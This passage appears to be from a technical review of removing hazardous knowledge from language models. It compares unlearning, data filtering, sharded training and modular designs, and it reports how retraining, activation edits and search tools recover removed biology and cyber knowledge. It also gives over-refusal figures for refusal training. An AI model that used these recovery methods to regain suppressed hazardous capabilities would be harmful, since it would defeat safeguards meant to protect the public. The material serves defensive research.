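Further training typically undoes the effects of even the best unlearning methods within dozens of steps, according to the review *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Developers of resistant methods often report that their methods withstand thousands of training examples or more. When other researchers attack the same methods, the best ones withstand only around several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

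UNDO is one of the stronger candidates. In the language and arithmetic tests, it held up under 40 and 500 steps of retraining, while two earlier methods designed to resist relearning deteriorated. The results were less clear on the WMDP questions with Gemma 2, an existing model with two billion weights. UNDO slowed relearning too, but its MMLU score was 4.88% lower, and other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and usefulness. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on text equal to just 0.015% of its original training data.

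Xiao and colleagues report much smaller losses. Using Deeb and Roger's design, they unlearned a set of WMDP biology questions, retrained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. They combined their method with *MLP Breaking*, which trains parts of each layer to produce outputs unlike their original ones, and *CIR*, which removes the dominant directions from every weight update. The original Llama 3.1 scored 64.0% on biology and 65.1% on MMLU.

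| Method | Biology, after unlearning | Biology, after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
| MLP Breaking | 29.9% | 58.8% | 58.7% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 22.1% | 29.7% | 64.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and minor component unlearning | 22.8% | 26.4% | 64.5% |

The score in the last row is close to chance after retraining, and the model lost less than a point on MMLU. Most of the improvement comes from CIR. The scores in the last two rows differ by about three points, which may be noise, because Deeb and Roger put the margin of error at up to 5.5 points for two runs of 157 questions. The difference was larger on cybersecurity, where adding minor component unlearning lowered the score after retraining from 37.2% to 31.6%.

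RMU also did far more damage here than in its original tests, lowering MMLU scores by about 20 points instead of 1.5 to 4. The setting was different, but this is a reason not to treat the table as a final ranking. The new method also depends on which directions it removes. When Xiao and colleagues left out the average activation, the biology score after retraining rose to 35.4%, worse than without their method. They didn't test whether special prompts could bring the knowledge back.

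A different approach prepares the model for the attack during unlearning. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, explains that after NPO, very small changes to a model's weights reverse the forgetting. *Sharpness-aware minimization* therefore looks for weights at which the forgetting survives the worst small change. Xiao and colleagues found that its benefits were inconsistent and often came with a loss of usefulness. The method was also one of the two that deteriorated in the UNDO tests.

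Developers can also act before the model has learned the subject. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on text without medical research and regularly interrupted the training to suppress medical knowledge with a reversed loss. To catch up with an unfiltered model, a one-billion-weight model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as a model whose data had only been filtered. The method makes models somewhat worse on other text, and it can't be applied to a model that has already been trained.

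Having to fine-tune for many steps may still be only a small obstacle for an attacker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Getting suitable hazardous text could be harder than paying for the computation, but nobody knows by how much. These attacks also require access to the weights or a fine-tuning service. If a developer provides neither, resistance to unusual prompts matters more than resistance to fine-tuning.

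### What each test of forgetting can miss

The simplest test of unlearning is to ask the model direct questions and check that its score is near chance. This test can't distinguish a model that lacks the knowledge from one that can't express it. In one experiment cited in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, researchers altered an unlearned model's internal activity without changing its weights. Its score on the WMDP biology questions returned to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. Direct questions can also miss knowledge that appears when the question format changes.

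*Membership inference* estimates whether a particular text was in the training data. One common version checks the words in a text to which the model assigns the lowest probabilities. If even these probabilities are fairly high, the model was probably trained on the text. In the run from *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* that destroyed the model, the score fell from 70.8% to 26.1%, where 50% is chance. After retraining, it rose to 74.5%, higher than the original model's score, although the model got only 2.1% of the removed text right. The score recovered because probabilities rose faster for the removed text than for the retained text. Even an accurate score wouldn't show whether the model knows a procedure from other texts.

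*Probes* are small classifiers trained to read an answer from the model's activations. They can find knowledge that the model doesn't express, but they can't detect knowledge in the weights that doesn't reach the activations. RMU scrambles the activations, so it is likely to pass this test whether or not the knowledge is gone. The probes in *The WMDP Benchmark* found almost nothing, but most of the lost accuracy returned when Deeb and Roger retrained an RMU model that the WMDP team had released.

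Relearning is the most demanding of these tests, but both positive and negative results can mislead. If the retraining text contains the answers, the model may learn them again. Deeb and Roger avoided this by retraining on unrelated facts, but that isn't possible for a skill such as programming, or for a procedure whose steps follow from one another. Failing to recover the knowledge doesn't prove that it was removed. Their test could miss facts hidden separately in different parts of the model, and a different learning rate might succeed where the first one failed. Deeb and Roger recovered the knowledge from a model that its developers had designed to resist fine-tuning, after trying a wide range of settings.

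Attempts to extract knowledge can also produce it by chance or force it into the output. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend running the same attack on strings that the model never learned. If the attack "recovers" those too, its success isn't evidence that the model remembers anything.

The remaining test compares the unlearned model with one that never saw the material. It provides a baseline that the other tests lack, but it requires training the second model on almost perfectly filtered data. The comparison must also go beyond outputs, because the bilingual model matched the oracle's outputs and still relearned Korean much faster. Lee and colleagues retrained both models at several learning rates and compared each model's fastest recovery.

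Even a model that never had the information may learn it quickly. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) constructs cases in which the weights contain no information about the removed data, yet a single training step restores the ability. A developer who wants to publish a model therefore needs to show that the knowledge is absent and measure how much training would restore it.

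## Do marking, compaction and rebuilding have counterparts in model training?

Each of the three ways a search engine deletes a document has a rough counterpart in model training. Refusing to answer resembles marking, retraining one part of a divided model resembles compaction, and training a new model on filtered data resembles a full rebuild. The comparisons fail mostly because a search engine deletes documents that someone has already identified, while a developer usually wants to remove a whole subject.

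### Marking and refusal

A tombstone blocks access to a document's data but leaves the data in place. Refusal training does much the same to knowledge in a model's weights, as do filters that check a user's question or the model's answer. Neither works against someone who has the underlying files, so O'Brien and colleagues consider suppression plausible only where people use the model through an interface its developer monitors.

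Refusal is much less precise than a tombstone, though. A tombstone identifies note 7 by its number, so the engine drops only that note from the results, however someone words the query. A filter relies on wording to detect whether a question or answer concerns the forbidden subject, so it misses some hazardous ones and blocks some harmless ones.

*Mark, Don't Erase* measured both kinds of error in a model with 14 billion weights. After ordinary refusal training, the model refused 94.7% of the WMDP biology questions, but also 48.2% of questions from a general virology exam. A tombstone would block 100% of the records it marks and 0% of the others.

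The paper's own method looks more like marking because it puts a special mark in front of hazardous sentences in the training text. A model trained this way refused 87.9% of the WMDP questions and 30.1% of the virology questions, which is more selective but still far from exact. The marks exist only in the training text, so there is no list of marked sentences to check when someone asks a question.

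A tombstone is usually the first stage of erasure, because a later merge drops the marked data. No similar step follows a refusal, so the knowledge stays in the weights until the developer changes or replaces them. Most unlearning belongs with refusal, because brief retraining brings much of the knowledge back.

### Compaction and SISA training

The nearest counterpart to compaction is SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, designed it to limit how much of a system each training example can affect:

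1. The developer divides the training data at random into *shards*.
2. A separate model learns from each shard, without exchanging anything with the others.
3. Each model receives its shard in *slices*, and the developer saves a copy of its weights before adding each new slice.
4. To answer a question, all the models vote.
5. To delete a document, the developer retrains only the model for that document's shard, starting from the copy saved before the document's slice.

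With 20 shards, deleting one document means retraining one model on 5% of the data. The saved copies reduce that work by at most a third on average. The retrained system meets the strict test of equivalence because it could equally have come from training without the document.

Several deletions may fall in the same shard, so the developer can save work by collecting them and retraining once, much as a search engine lets marked documents build up before a merge. If *K* deletions fall at random among *S* shards, the expected share of shards affected is

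1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*K*

For 20 deletions and 20 shards, this is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, so the developer has to retrain about 13 of the 20 models. For 60 deletions it is about 95%. Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found in their experiments that sharding saved time only when the number of deletions was less than three times the number of shards.

SISA would also allow a closer counterpart to a tombstone than refusal is. After deleting a document, the developer could leave its shard's model out of the vote until that model is retrained. The other 19 models were not trained on the document, so it would stop affecting the answers immediately, however a user worded the question.

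The main drawback of SISA is lower accuracy. A merge copies the remaining entries unchanged, but SISA splits the training data among separate models. The results in the table use 20 shards of 50 slices each, so each model is trained on a twentieth of the data, which may be too little for a difficult task.

| Task | Deletions | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying shoppers by their purchases | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
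| Reading house numbers in photographs | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| Recognising 1,000 kinds of object (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss of accuracy by starting every shard's model from one already trained on public images. In a test with 10 shards, accuracy then fell by only about 4 points. But the scheme doesn't cover the shared starting model, so a deletion request can't remove anything that model has learned. A language model built this way would get most of its knowledge, including any hazardous knowledge, from the shared model.

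SISA is also poorly suited to removing a subject. O'Brien and colleagues' keyword filter flagged 8.42% of about 410 million web documents, or 34.5 million. Dividing these at random among 20 shards would put about 1.7 million in each. Even if only one in 1,000 of the flagged documents were hazardous, every shard would contain about 1,700 hazardous documents, and the developer would have to retrain all 20 models.

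Bourtoule and colleagues suggest grouping the data that people are most likely to want deleted, so that most requests affect only a few small shards. To do this for hazardous knowledge, a developer would have to identify the subject before training, and could then leave the text out instead.

### Rebuilding and filtered pretraining

The counterpart of a full rebuild is to pretrain a new model on data without the hazardous text. Pretraining is a language model's main training run and starts from random weights, so nothing carries over from the old weights, just as nothing carries over from an old index to a rebuilt one.

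In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues did this with models of 6.9 billion weights. Each learned from 550 billion tokens, of which the last 50 billion contained more scientific and instructional text. The researchers compared three versions of the data:

- *No filter* kept everything.
- The *strong filter* removed every document that the keyword filter flagged, which was 8.42% in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage.
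- The *weak filter* did the same in the main stage, but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed only 4.96%.

Many of the public WMDP biology questions can be answered correctly from the answer choices alone. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46%, and three other models all got the same 405 questions right without seeing the question text. The researchers therefore dropped those 405 questions and used the other 868. In a separate test, the model didn't see the choices, and the software checked which answer the model gave the highest probability.

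| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| WMDP biology, choices hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, academic subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of MMLU and three other general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

When the answer choices were hidden, the filtered models scored about 25%, the level of guessing, but on multiple-choice questions their margin above chance was at least half the unfiltered model's. Filtering hardly changed general ability. The unfiltered model wasn't strong, so the experiment doesn't show how well filtering would work on a much stronger model.

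The researchers then retrained the models on papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with earlier safeguards added after pretraining. One of those safeguards, *circuit breaking*, trains a model to scramble its activations on harmful text. Retraining on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions unchanged.

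O'Brien and colleagues tested how well the models could still use hazardous text in a prompt, using 1,000 questions that another model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Filtered models with circuit breaking mostly couldn't use the abstracts, but every defence failed when the researchers both retrained the models and gave them the abstracts.

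The researchers also tried adding false biology documents to the training data, somewhat as an operator might overwrite deleted data on a disk. This worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores on hazardous questions. They suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with biology and helped them guess.

### Does filtering work as well elsewhere?

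In Anthropic's 2025 study, Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. A model trained without the weapons-related text that their best filter caught scored 30.8% on WMDP, compared with 33.7% for an unfiltered model, and showed no significant drop on general tests. Filtering removed a third of the margin above chance, so the model still learned most of the little that the unfiltered one knew. Chen and colleagues left retraining attacks to future work.

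Rathi and Radford got much stronger results by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. The largest token-filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with a 7,000th of the computation. With whole documents removed, the equivalent unfiltered model needed about a 30th. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models, and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) also reports that filtering scales well.

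Rathi and Radford also retrained their models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered one. The model with tokens removed needed 13 times as much text as one unlearned with RMU, but the model with whole documents removed needed only 1.5 times as much.

Rathi and Radford's results partly contradict the finding in *Mark, Don't Erase* that having learned the hazardous material makes a model's refusals more precise. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused twice as many medical questions as the unfiltered model, and refused general questions hardly more often. But the filtered models were worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. They seem to recognise medicine as an unfamiliar subject, which helps a developer who wants to block the whole subject but not one who wants to block only a dangerous part of it.

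More recent studies give reasons to doubt that the effects of filtering last. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn from protein sequences. The models became worse at predicting viral proteins but stayed about as good at predicting others. Retraining on the missing protein families restored the lost performance, and the computing cost only about $80 even for the largest model, which has three billion weights.

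Glarou and Jaggi found that a filtered model with about a billion weights caught up on medical text after 100,000 tokens. Suppressing the subject during pretraining as well raised this to 2.09 million, still far below the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' test. But the studies measured different things, and Glarou and Jaggi's measure was how well a model predicts medical text. That may improve as the model picks up vocabulary and style, before it can answer many questions.

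*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* examines why the *Deep Ignorance* models resisted retraining. When the researchers altered the weights without changing any model's answers, the filtered models' advantage could disappear or even reverse. The missing text therefore can't fully explain the original difference.

An index rebuilt without note 7 cannot return it, but a model trained on filtered data may still reconstruct what the filter removed, as CommonCanvas did with Mickey Mouse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* lists as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge in practice from harmless data that passed a filter.

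Some developers already filter their pretraining data, but outsiders can rarely tell how thoroughly. OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the data for its open-weight model (Fortune, 2025). Model cards, the documents developers publish about their models, often omit how much data the developers removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data, and says future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms.

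### What each operation costs

The costs below assume $3 an hour for a 48-core server and $4 an hour for an H100, an Nvidia processor used to train models. The H100 price comes from Maiwald and colleagues, and the server price is only a round figure for comparison.

Pretraining one *Deep Ignorance* model took about 15,632 H100-hours, or five days on 128 processors, which comes to about $63,000. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining runs under a $476,000 contract. Larger models cost far more because computation is roughly proportional to the number of weights times the number of training tokens. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, would cost about $6.3 million.

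Filtering occupied 80 H100s for about a day and a half, or 2,880 H100-hours, at a cost of about $11,500. It took 18% as much processor time as training one model but added at most 0.83% to the number of calculations, so the number of calculations understates the cost. A developer can use the filtered data for several models, which can lower the cost per model.

If a SISA system with 20 shards cost the same to train in total, retraining one shard from scratch would take about 780 H100-hours and cost $3,100. The closest available figure for unlearning comes from a similar kind of training, retraining a *Deep Ignorance* model on hazardous papers. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one run took about 10 hours on a single H200, a newer Nvidia processor, and cost about $50. A developer may need many trial runs, though, to find good settings for unlearning.

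Pretraining a model just to remove one subject is therefore hard to justify, but filtering the data for a model the developer already plans to train is much cheaper. In the *Deep Ignorance* example, the extra cost would be about $11,500 instead of $63,000. The developer could rely on refusal and unlearning until the new model is ready, much as a search engine relies on a tombstone until the next merge. This works only if the developer still controls access to the old model.

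The table matches each index operation with its nearest counterpart in training.

| Search index | Time and cost | Model training | Time and cost | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark one document | 10 nanoseconds, practically free | Refusal training or unlearning | About 10 processor-hours, $50 (estimated from a similar run) | A mark is exact, but a model must recognise every wording |
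| Merge a 5-gigabyte segment | Under 2 minutes, under $0.10 | Retrain one of 20 shards | About 780 processor-hours, $3,100 | Sharding lowers accuracy, and one subject can affect every shard |
| Rebuild an index of 100 million embeddings | 1.5 to 2 hours, $4.50 to $6 | Pretrain on filtered data | 15,632 processor-hours, $63,000, plus filtering | A model may infer or relearn what the filter removed |

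## Can a model be built so that its knowledge can be deleted like a record?

Several research groups have built models in which some of the knowledge is stored in a known location. Some designs keep facts in a database outside the model. Others direct chosen material into particular weights, which the developer can later switch off or set to zero. In small tests, both approaches removed knowledge more cleanly than unlearning did in an ordinary model. But they remove only what a particular record or set of texts contributed, and a model may still be able to infer the rest.

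### Keeping facts in a database

*SILO Language Models* (2023) describes a design meant to reduce legal risk. The developers trained the weights only on text with permissive licences and put other text in a separate datastore. To predict each word, the software finds passages in the datastore similar to the text so far, then combines the probabilities of the words that followed them with the model's own. If the model gives a word a probability of 2% and the retrieved passages give it 60%, an equal mix gives 31%. Deleting a text from the datastore ends its influence because the weights were never trained on it.

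Without the datastore, the model did well on the kinds of text it was trained on but poorly on others. Adding the datastore greatly reduced that gap. For hazardous knowledge, this design amounts to filtered pretraining with a memory store attached, so the developer still has to identify the hazardous text before training.

*Limited memory language models* separate facts from language within the same text. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, built them in four steps:

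1. A helper model finds facts in the training text and stores each as a database row, such as "Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769".
2. It inserts a lookup for that row into the text, followed by the value the database returns.
3. During training, the loss leaves out the returned value.
4. In use, the model writes a lookup when it needs a fact, and continues from the value it receives.

Step 3 discourages memorisation. Training penalises an ordinary model for giving the correct date a low probability, which pushes it to memorise the date. A limited memory model's loss excludes the date, so training rewards it for writing the right lookup but not for guessing the result.

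The researchers made 54.6 million rows from Wikipedia. When their 382-million-weight model wrote short biographies, a trusted source supported 31.9% of the facts, compared with 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text. The two models did about equally well on tests of language understanding.

Zhao and colleagues tested forgetting by deleting the rows for 5% of the TOFU data, which is about invented authors. A statistical test then found no significant difference between their model and one that had never seen the deleted data, though this doesn't prove that the two models were the same. The deletion didn't reduce performance on other material, whereas negative preference optimization made the model less useful in the same experiment.

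### What remains after deleting a row

Some knowledge stays in the weights. With the whole database switched off, the limited memory model still completed 38.5% of short factual statements correctly, compared with 52.0% for the ordinary model. Some of the correct answers were probably guesses. For example, one statement about a man born in 1968 breaks off after "is an Indian", and a model could guess "actor" without having heard of him.

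In *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, Raeesi and Roed (2026) ran 12,228 tests in which they deleted an individual fact under all its known names, then asked the model about it with lookups on and off. With lookups off, the model gave the deleted answer 0.11% of the time. That may understate what the weights hold, because the settings still pushed the model to make a lookup, which returned "unknown" and may have left the model little chance to answer from memory.

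With lookups on, the model sometimes found deleted answers in other rows. After the researchers deleted the row giving Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, the model got the answer from another row about the seat of government. It recovered answers this way in 0.7% of tests on the original database and 13.6% on a small one that the researchers had filled with other ways to reach the same answers. The model had answered only about 33% of questions on the small database correctly before the deletions, so its accuracy afterwards was still roughly two-fifths of what it had been.

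The search settings may have contributed. If no row was similar enough to a query, the software returned the closest one anyway. An operator could make it return nothing instead, at the risk of losing some correct answers to harmless questions.

*Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a newer version, stores free-form pieces of text instead of rows. Each piece is linked to its source document, so an operator could delete everything taken from one hazardous paper. The database draws on 2.2 billion pieces from web pages and Wikipedia, so it can cover much more than encyclopaedia-style facts. On a set of difficult factual questions, a model with 360 million weights scored 21.7% with the database on and 0.5% with it off. An ordinary model of the same size scored 1.3%.

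Neither version has an obvious way to store a whole procedure. Zhao and colleagues limit their rows to single facts about people and things. Feldman and colleagues mark the shortest piece of text that answers a question, and the model still learns from the words around it. If note 7 were in the training text, its quantities might go into the database and the order of its steps into the weights. Deleting the database entries would then remove only part of the procedure.

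### Steering a subject into removable weights

*Gradient Routing* (2024) describes a way to train a model so that text on a chosen subject mostly affects a chosen part of the model. During training, software calculates a *gradient* for each weight, which shows how to change that weight to predict the text better. Gradient routing blocks some of these changes, depending on the text.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a stricter version called *selective gradient masking*. It works as follows:

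1. The developer reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject.
2. A classifier labels text as unwanted or safe, and leaves uncertain text unlabelled.
3. When the model trains on unwanted text, it uses all its weights, but only the reserved ones change.
4. When it trains on safe text, the software sets the reserved weights to zero, so the others learn to work without them.
5. When it trains on unlabelled text, all the weights are active and can change.
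6. After training, the developer permanently sets the reserved weights to zero.

Suppose a model's answer is the sum of a general weight of 3 and a reserved weight of 0, and training on an unwanted text raises the answer to 5. Ordinary training would raise both weights equally, to 4 and 1. Deleting the reserved weight would then leave an answer of 4, halfway to the unwanted one. With masking, the text can change only the reserved weight, which rises to 2, so deleting that weight returns the answer to 3.

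The example also shows why the method tolerates missing labels. If the model is next trained on an unlabelled text that also calls for 5, its two weights already give the right answer, so there is no error to correct and the general weight stays at 3. In a real model the effect is only partial, but labelled examples still help direct what the model learns from later, unlabelled ones into the reserved weights.

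Shilov and colleagues measured this by training a model with 64 million weights on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. In effect, about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the general weights. If they had filtered the data instead, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled Spanish. Leakage was lower in larger models, though the largest was tiny by current standards.

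The researchers then removed biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. They retrained it and several others on biology until each predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Also filtering out medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
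| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Masking matched the strictest filter while preserving more knowledge of neighbouring subjects. Part of its resistance may come from the model being slightly weaker overall, since the model was also a little worse at general text. The models were too small for a meaningful test on the WMDP questions, so the results measure how well they predicted biology text, not whether they could answer hazardous questions.

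### Removing modules or single sources

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* describes *gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM), a method that gives each restricted subject its own small module. The subjects in the paper are virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. With four modules, a developer can make 16 versions of the model from one training run, and could give a vetted virology laboratory a version that the public can't use. For a public release, the developer could delete the restricted modules from the model's files.

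GRAM also worked better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. After a subject was removed, the GRAM model predicted text on it as well as an ordinary model that had completed 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. Even GRAM's figure is this high partly because much of what a small model needs to predict a virology paper is general scientific English. Removal had a larger effect on the restricted subjects as the researchers increased the models from 50 million to 5 billion weights.

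In *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025), data owners train the modules separately. Each owner freezes a copy of a public model and trains a new module, called an *expert*, alongside it on private data. The software later combines the experts, and a *router* selects which ones process each token. To withdraw their data, an owner removes their expert and its entry in the router.

No other expert has learned from that data, so this comes close to the strict standard of equivalence. A trace could remain if the developers use an optional step that tunes the router on public text resembling the private data. In a test, removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but hardly affected its performance on unrelated tasks. As with SISA, though, removing one hazardous paper would mean dropping or retraining a whole module, and anything hazardous in the shared public model would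 remain.

*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes deletion at a much finer level. The researchers trained a model with a billion weights on about six million Wikipedia articles so that each article could be removed separately. Each layer has 500 shared *neurons*, small units that respond to patterns in the text, and a pool of 8,000 others. An article's title determines which 100 neurons from the pool are active when the model trains on it. Details found only in that article tend to collect in those 100 neurons, because those neurons receive less interference from other articles than the shared ones do. To remove the article, the software stops using that combination of neurons.

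Switching off an article's combination of neurons leaves the weights in place, so someone with the files and the article's title could work out the combination and switch it back on. The developer can instead set the article's 100 neurons to zero, but each neuron in the pool serves about 75,000 articles. Each deletion would remove one-eightieth of the neurons still in use, so after 55 deletions only about half the pool would be left. Zeroing neurons may be acceptable for removing one large hazardous source, but not for frequent requests. The experiments tested switching combinations off, so they don't show how much damage repeated erasure would do.

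The method held up well against retraining. Ghosal and colleagues trained another model on web text and the Harry Potter books, then disabled the books' neurons. When they retrained it on part of the books, it relearned at about the same speed as a model that had never seen them. By contrast, retraining reversed negative preference optimization within ten steps.

### Lookup tables inside models

Some recent models contain a component that looks more like an index. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026) introduced Engram, a large table of learned embeddings inside the model. As the model reads, the software uses the last few tokens to calculate row numbers and adds the contents of those rows to the model's computation. The same phrase always leads to the same rows. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses Engram in two layers of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026).

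Switching off the table severely reduces a model's factual knowledge but largely preserves its ability to understand and reason about information in the prompt, so the table is a promising place to delete facts. But each row is tied to a phrase rather than a fact, so many facts about one person share rows, and a reworded question about a single fact may use different ones.

In *EngramEdit*, Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested whether they could change facts by editing only the table. Their method writes several versions of a question, finds the rows those versions use, and calculates changes to the rows that produce the new answer for every version. It makes smaller changes to rows that many other texts are likely to use. On one standard test, the edits worked for 99.5% of the original questions and 97.0% of reworded ones. The score on unrelated facts fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%.

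These edits replace one answer with another, such as a new employer for a person. Cai and colleagues did not test whether the old answer was gone, and it could remain in the rest of the model, which their method leaves unchanged. An operator removing a dangerous procedure also has no correct answer to replace it with. These experiments therefore show that the table can be edited, but not that deleting from it makes a model forget.

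*Kathleen Remembers* (2026) tested deletion from a memory inside a model. The memory is a list of numbers, made by adding up one list for each fact. If two facts contribute (2, 1) and (1, 3), the memory holds (3, 4), and subtracting (1, 3) leaves only the first fact. In tests with five facts, recall of the subtracted fact fell to chance and recall of the other four did not drop. But this memory holds only facts from the text the model is currently reading, and the software needs the original passage to calculate what to subtract, so the test provides little evidence about deleting knowledge from pretraining.

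### What each design gives up

All these designs need preparation before or during the main training run, so none can remove knowledge from an ordinary model that has already been trained. Their other measured drawbacks are fairly small, but most of the models tested were also fairly small.

| Design | Smallest thing an operator can remove | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limited memory model | One database row | Extra tokens for every lookup |
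| Selective gradient masking | One subject chosen before training | About 5% to 6% more computation for equal general performance |
| GRAM | One of several subjects chosen before training | Up to 10% more active weights in the affected layers |
| FlexOlmo | One data owner's expert | Average score of 47.8, compared with 51.5 for unrestricted training |
| Natively unlearnable model | One source, such as an article | None found on four general tests |

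The comparison is somewhat unfair to FlexOlmo because the unrestricted model used twice as much training computation. With equal computation, the unrestricted model scored 46.3, slightly below FlexOlmo. Developers would still face extra work at a larger scale. They also don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would mix the separated knowledge back together, a question that Ghosal and colleagues and *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* both leave open.

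### Is hazardous knowledge separable from general skill?

These designs remove a hazard only if the model's general abilities survive without the deleted material and are not enough to reconstruct it. The evidence that they survive is good, at least for facts. Limited memory models understand language about as well as ordinary ones, and the natively unlearnable model averaged 56.0% on general tests, compared with 55.5% for an ordinary model.

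Reconstruction is a harder problem. Ghosal and colleagues compared their model with one trained without the target articles. Both models failed on some facts that appeared in only one article but got others right. The researchers call the facts that both got right *inferred facts*, because a model can work them out from shared knowledge or a similar article. Keeping them meets the aim of equivalence but not incapacity. The model had only a billion weights, and one that reasons better could probably infer more.

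This problem is worse for a widely published hazard because of how these designs divide knowledge. In the natively unlearnable model, information repeated across many sources collects in the shared neurons. If 50 papers describe a dangerous technique, disabling one paper's neurons won't remove the technique from the model, and disabling the neurons for all 50 may not either. The developer would have to group the papers as one source before training. Ghosal and colleagues describe deletion requests that don't match a predefined source as an unsolved problem. Zhao and colleagues likewise intend general knowledge to stay in the weights, so their database would hold a substance's name or a date, but not an understanding of how infections spread.

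Grouping by subject is also difficult, because subjects overlap. When Shilov and colleagues filtered out only the biology articles, their model also became worse at medicine, chemistry and environmental science. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* acknowledges that it may be impossible to cleanly separate a dangerous ability from a useful one when the two overlap heavily. For example, finding out why an experiment failed takes much the same skill whether the experiment is harmless or dangerous, and that skill is not stored as a record that can be deleted.

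These designs are therefore most promising for details that appear in few places and a model can't infer, such as an exact quantity or an unusual step. Removing such a detail could matter a great deal if a procedure fails without it. If the danger comes from combining well-known steps, the model may retain all the necessary knowledge.

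## Does a deletion in one place hold when the others are left alone?

A deletion holds only if the agent cannot get the same knowledge elsewhere. After an operator deletes note 7, the agent may still know the procedure from its weights, find it with a tool such as web search, or get it from another agent that kept a copy. Xu and colleagues call a deletion *split forgetting* when it succeeds in one place but another place still reveals the material or lets someone reconstruct it.

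Suppose a model's weights supply a hazardous procedure in 80% of attempts, its memory store in 90% and web search in 70%, all independently. The chance that at least one of them works is 1 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 99.4%. Deleting the procedure from the memory store lowers this only to 94%, and unlearning it from the weights as well lowers it to 70%. In practice, the sources aren't independent. A widely published fact is likely to be available from all three, so deleting it from one achieves even less.

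Lin, Wang and Zhang (2026) point out in *Privacy Protection in Self-Evolving Personal Agents* that an agent may also have turned a stored fact into revised instructions for itself or into a reusable skill. They warn that these copies may remain even if the agent no longer uses the fact.

### Giving an unlearned model search tools

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, made models unlearn public knowledge about famous people (covered by the RWKU question set) and the Harry Potter novels (covered by MUSE Books). They asked each model about the forgotten material, first without tools and then as an agent that could search the web, a database of public figures and passages from the books. They call the return of unlearned knowledge through these tools *tool-mediated recovery*.

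The RWKU score is the share of the correct answer's words that appear in the response in the right order. If the answer is "Portland, Maine" and the response mentions only Maine, it scores 50%. The table shows scores on forgotten material, where lower means more forgetting. The unlearning method was negative preference optimization.

| Questions and model | Original, no tools | Original, with tools | Unlearned, no tools | Unlearned, with tools |
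|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWKU, Qwen-3-4B | 57.7 | 74.6 | 44.6 | 68.6 |
| RWKU, Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.3 | 67.6 | 35.1 | 61.7 |
| RWKU, Qwen-3-8B | 58.2 | 86.7 | 28.3 | 86.0 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-3-4B | 37.9 | 43.3 | 9.7 | 29.8 |
| MUSE Books, Qwen-2.5-7B | 17.7 | 34.9 | 10.0 | 32.9 |

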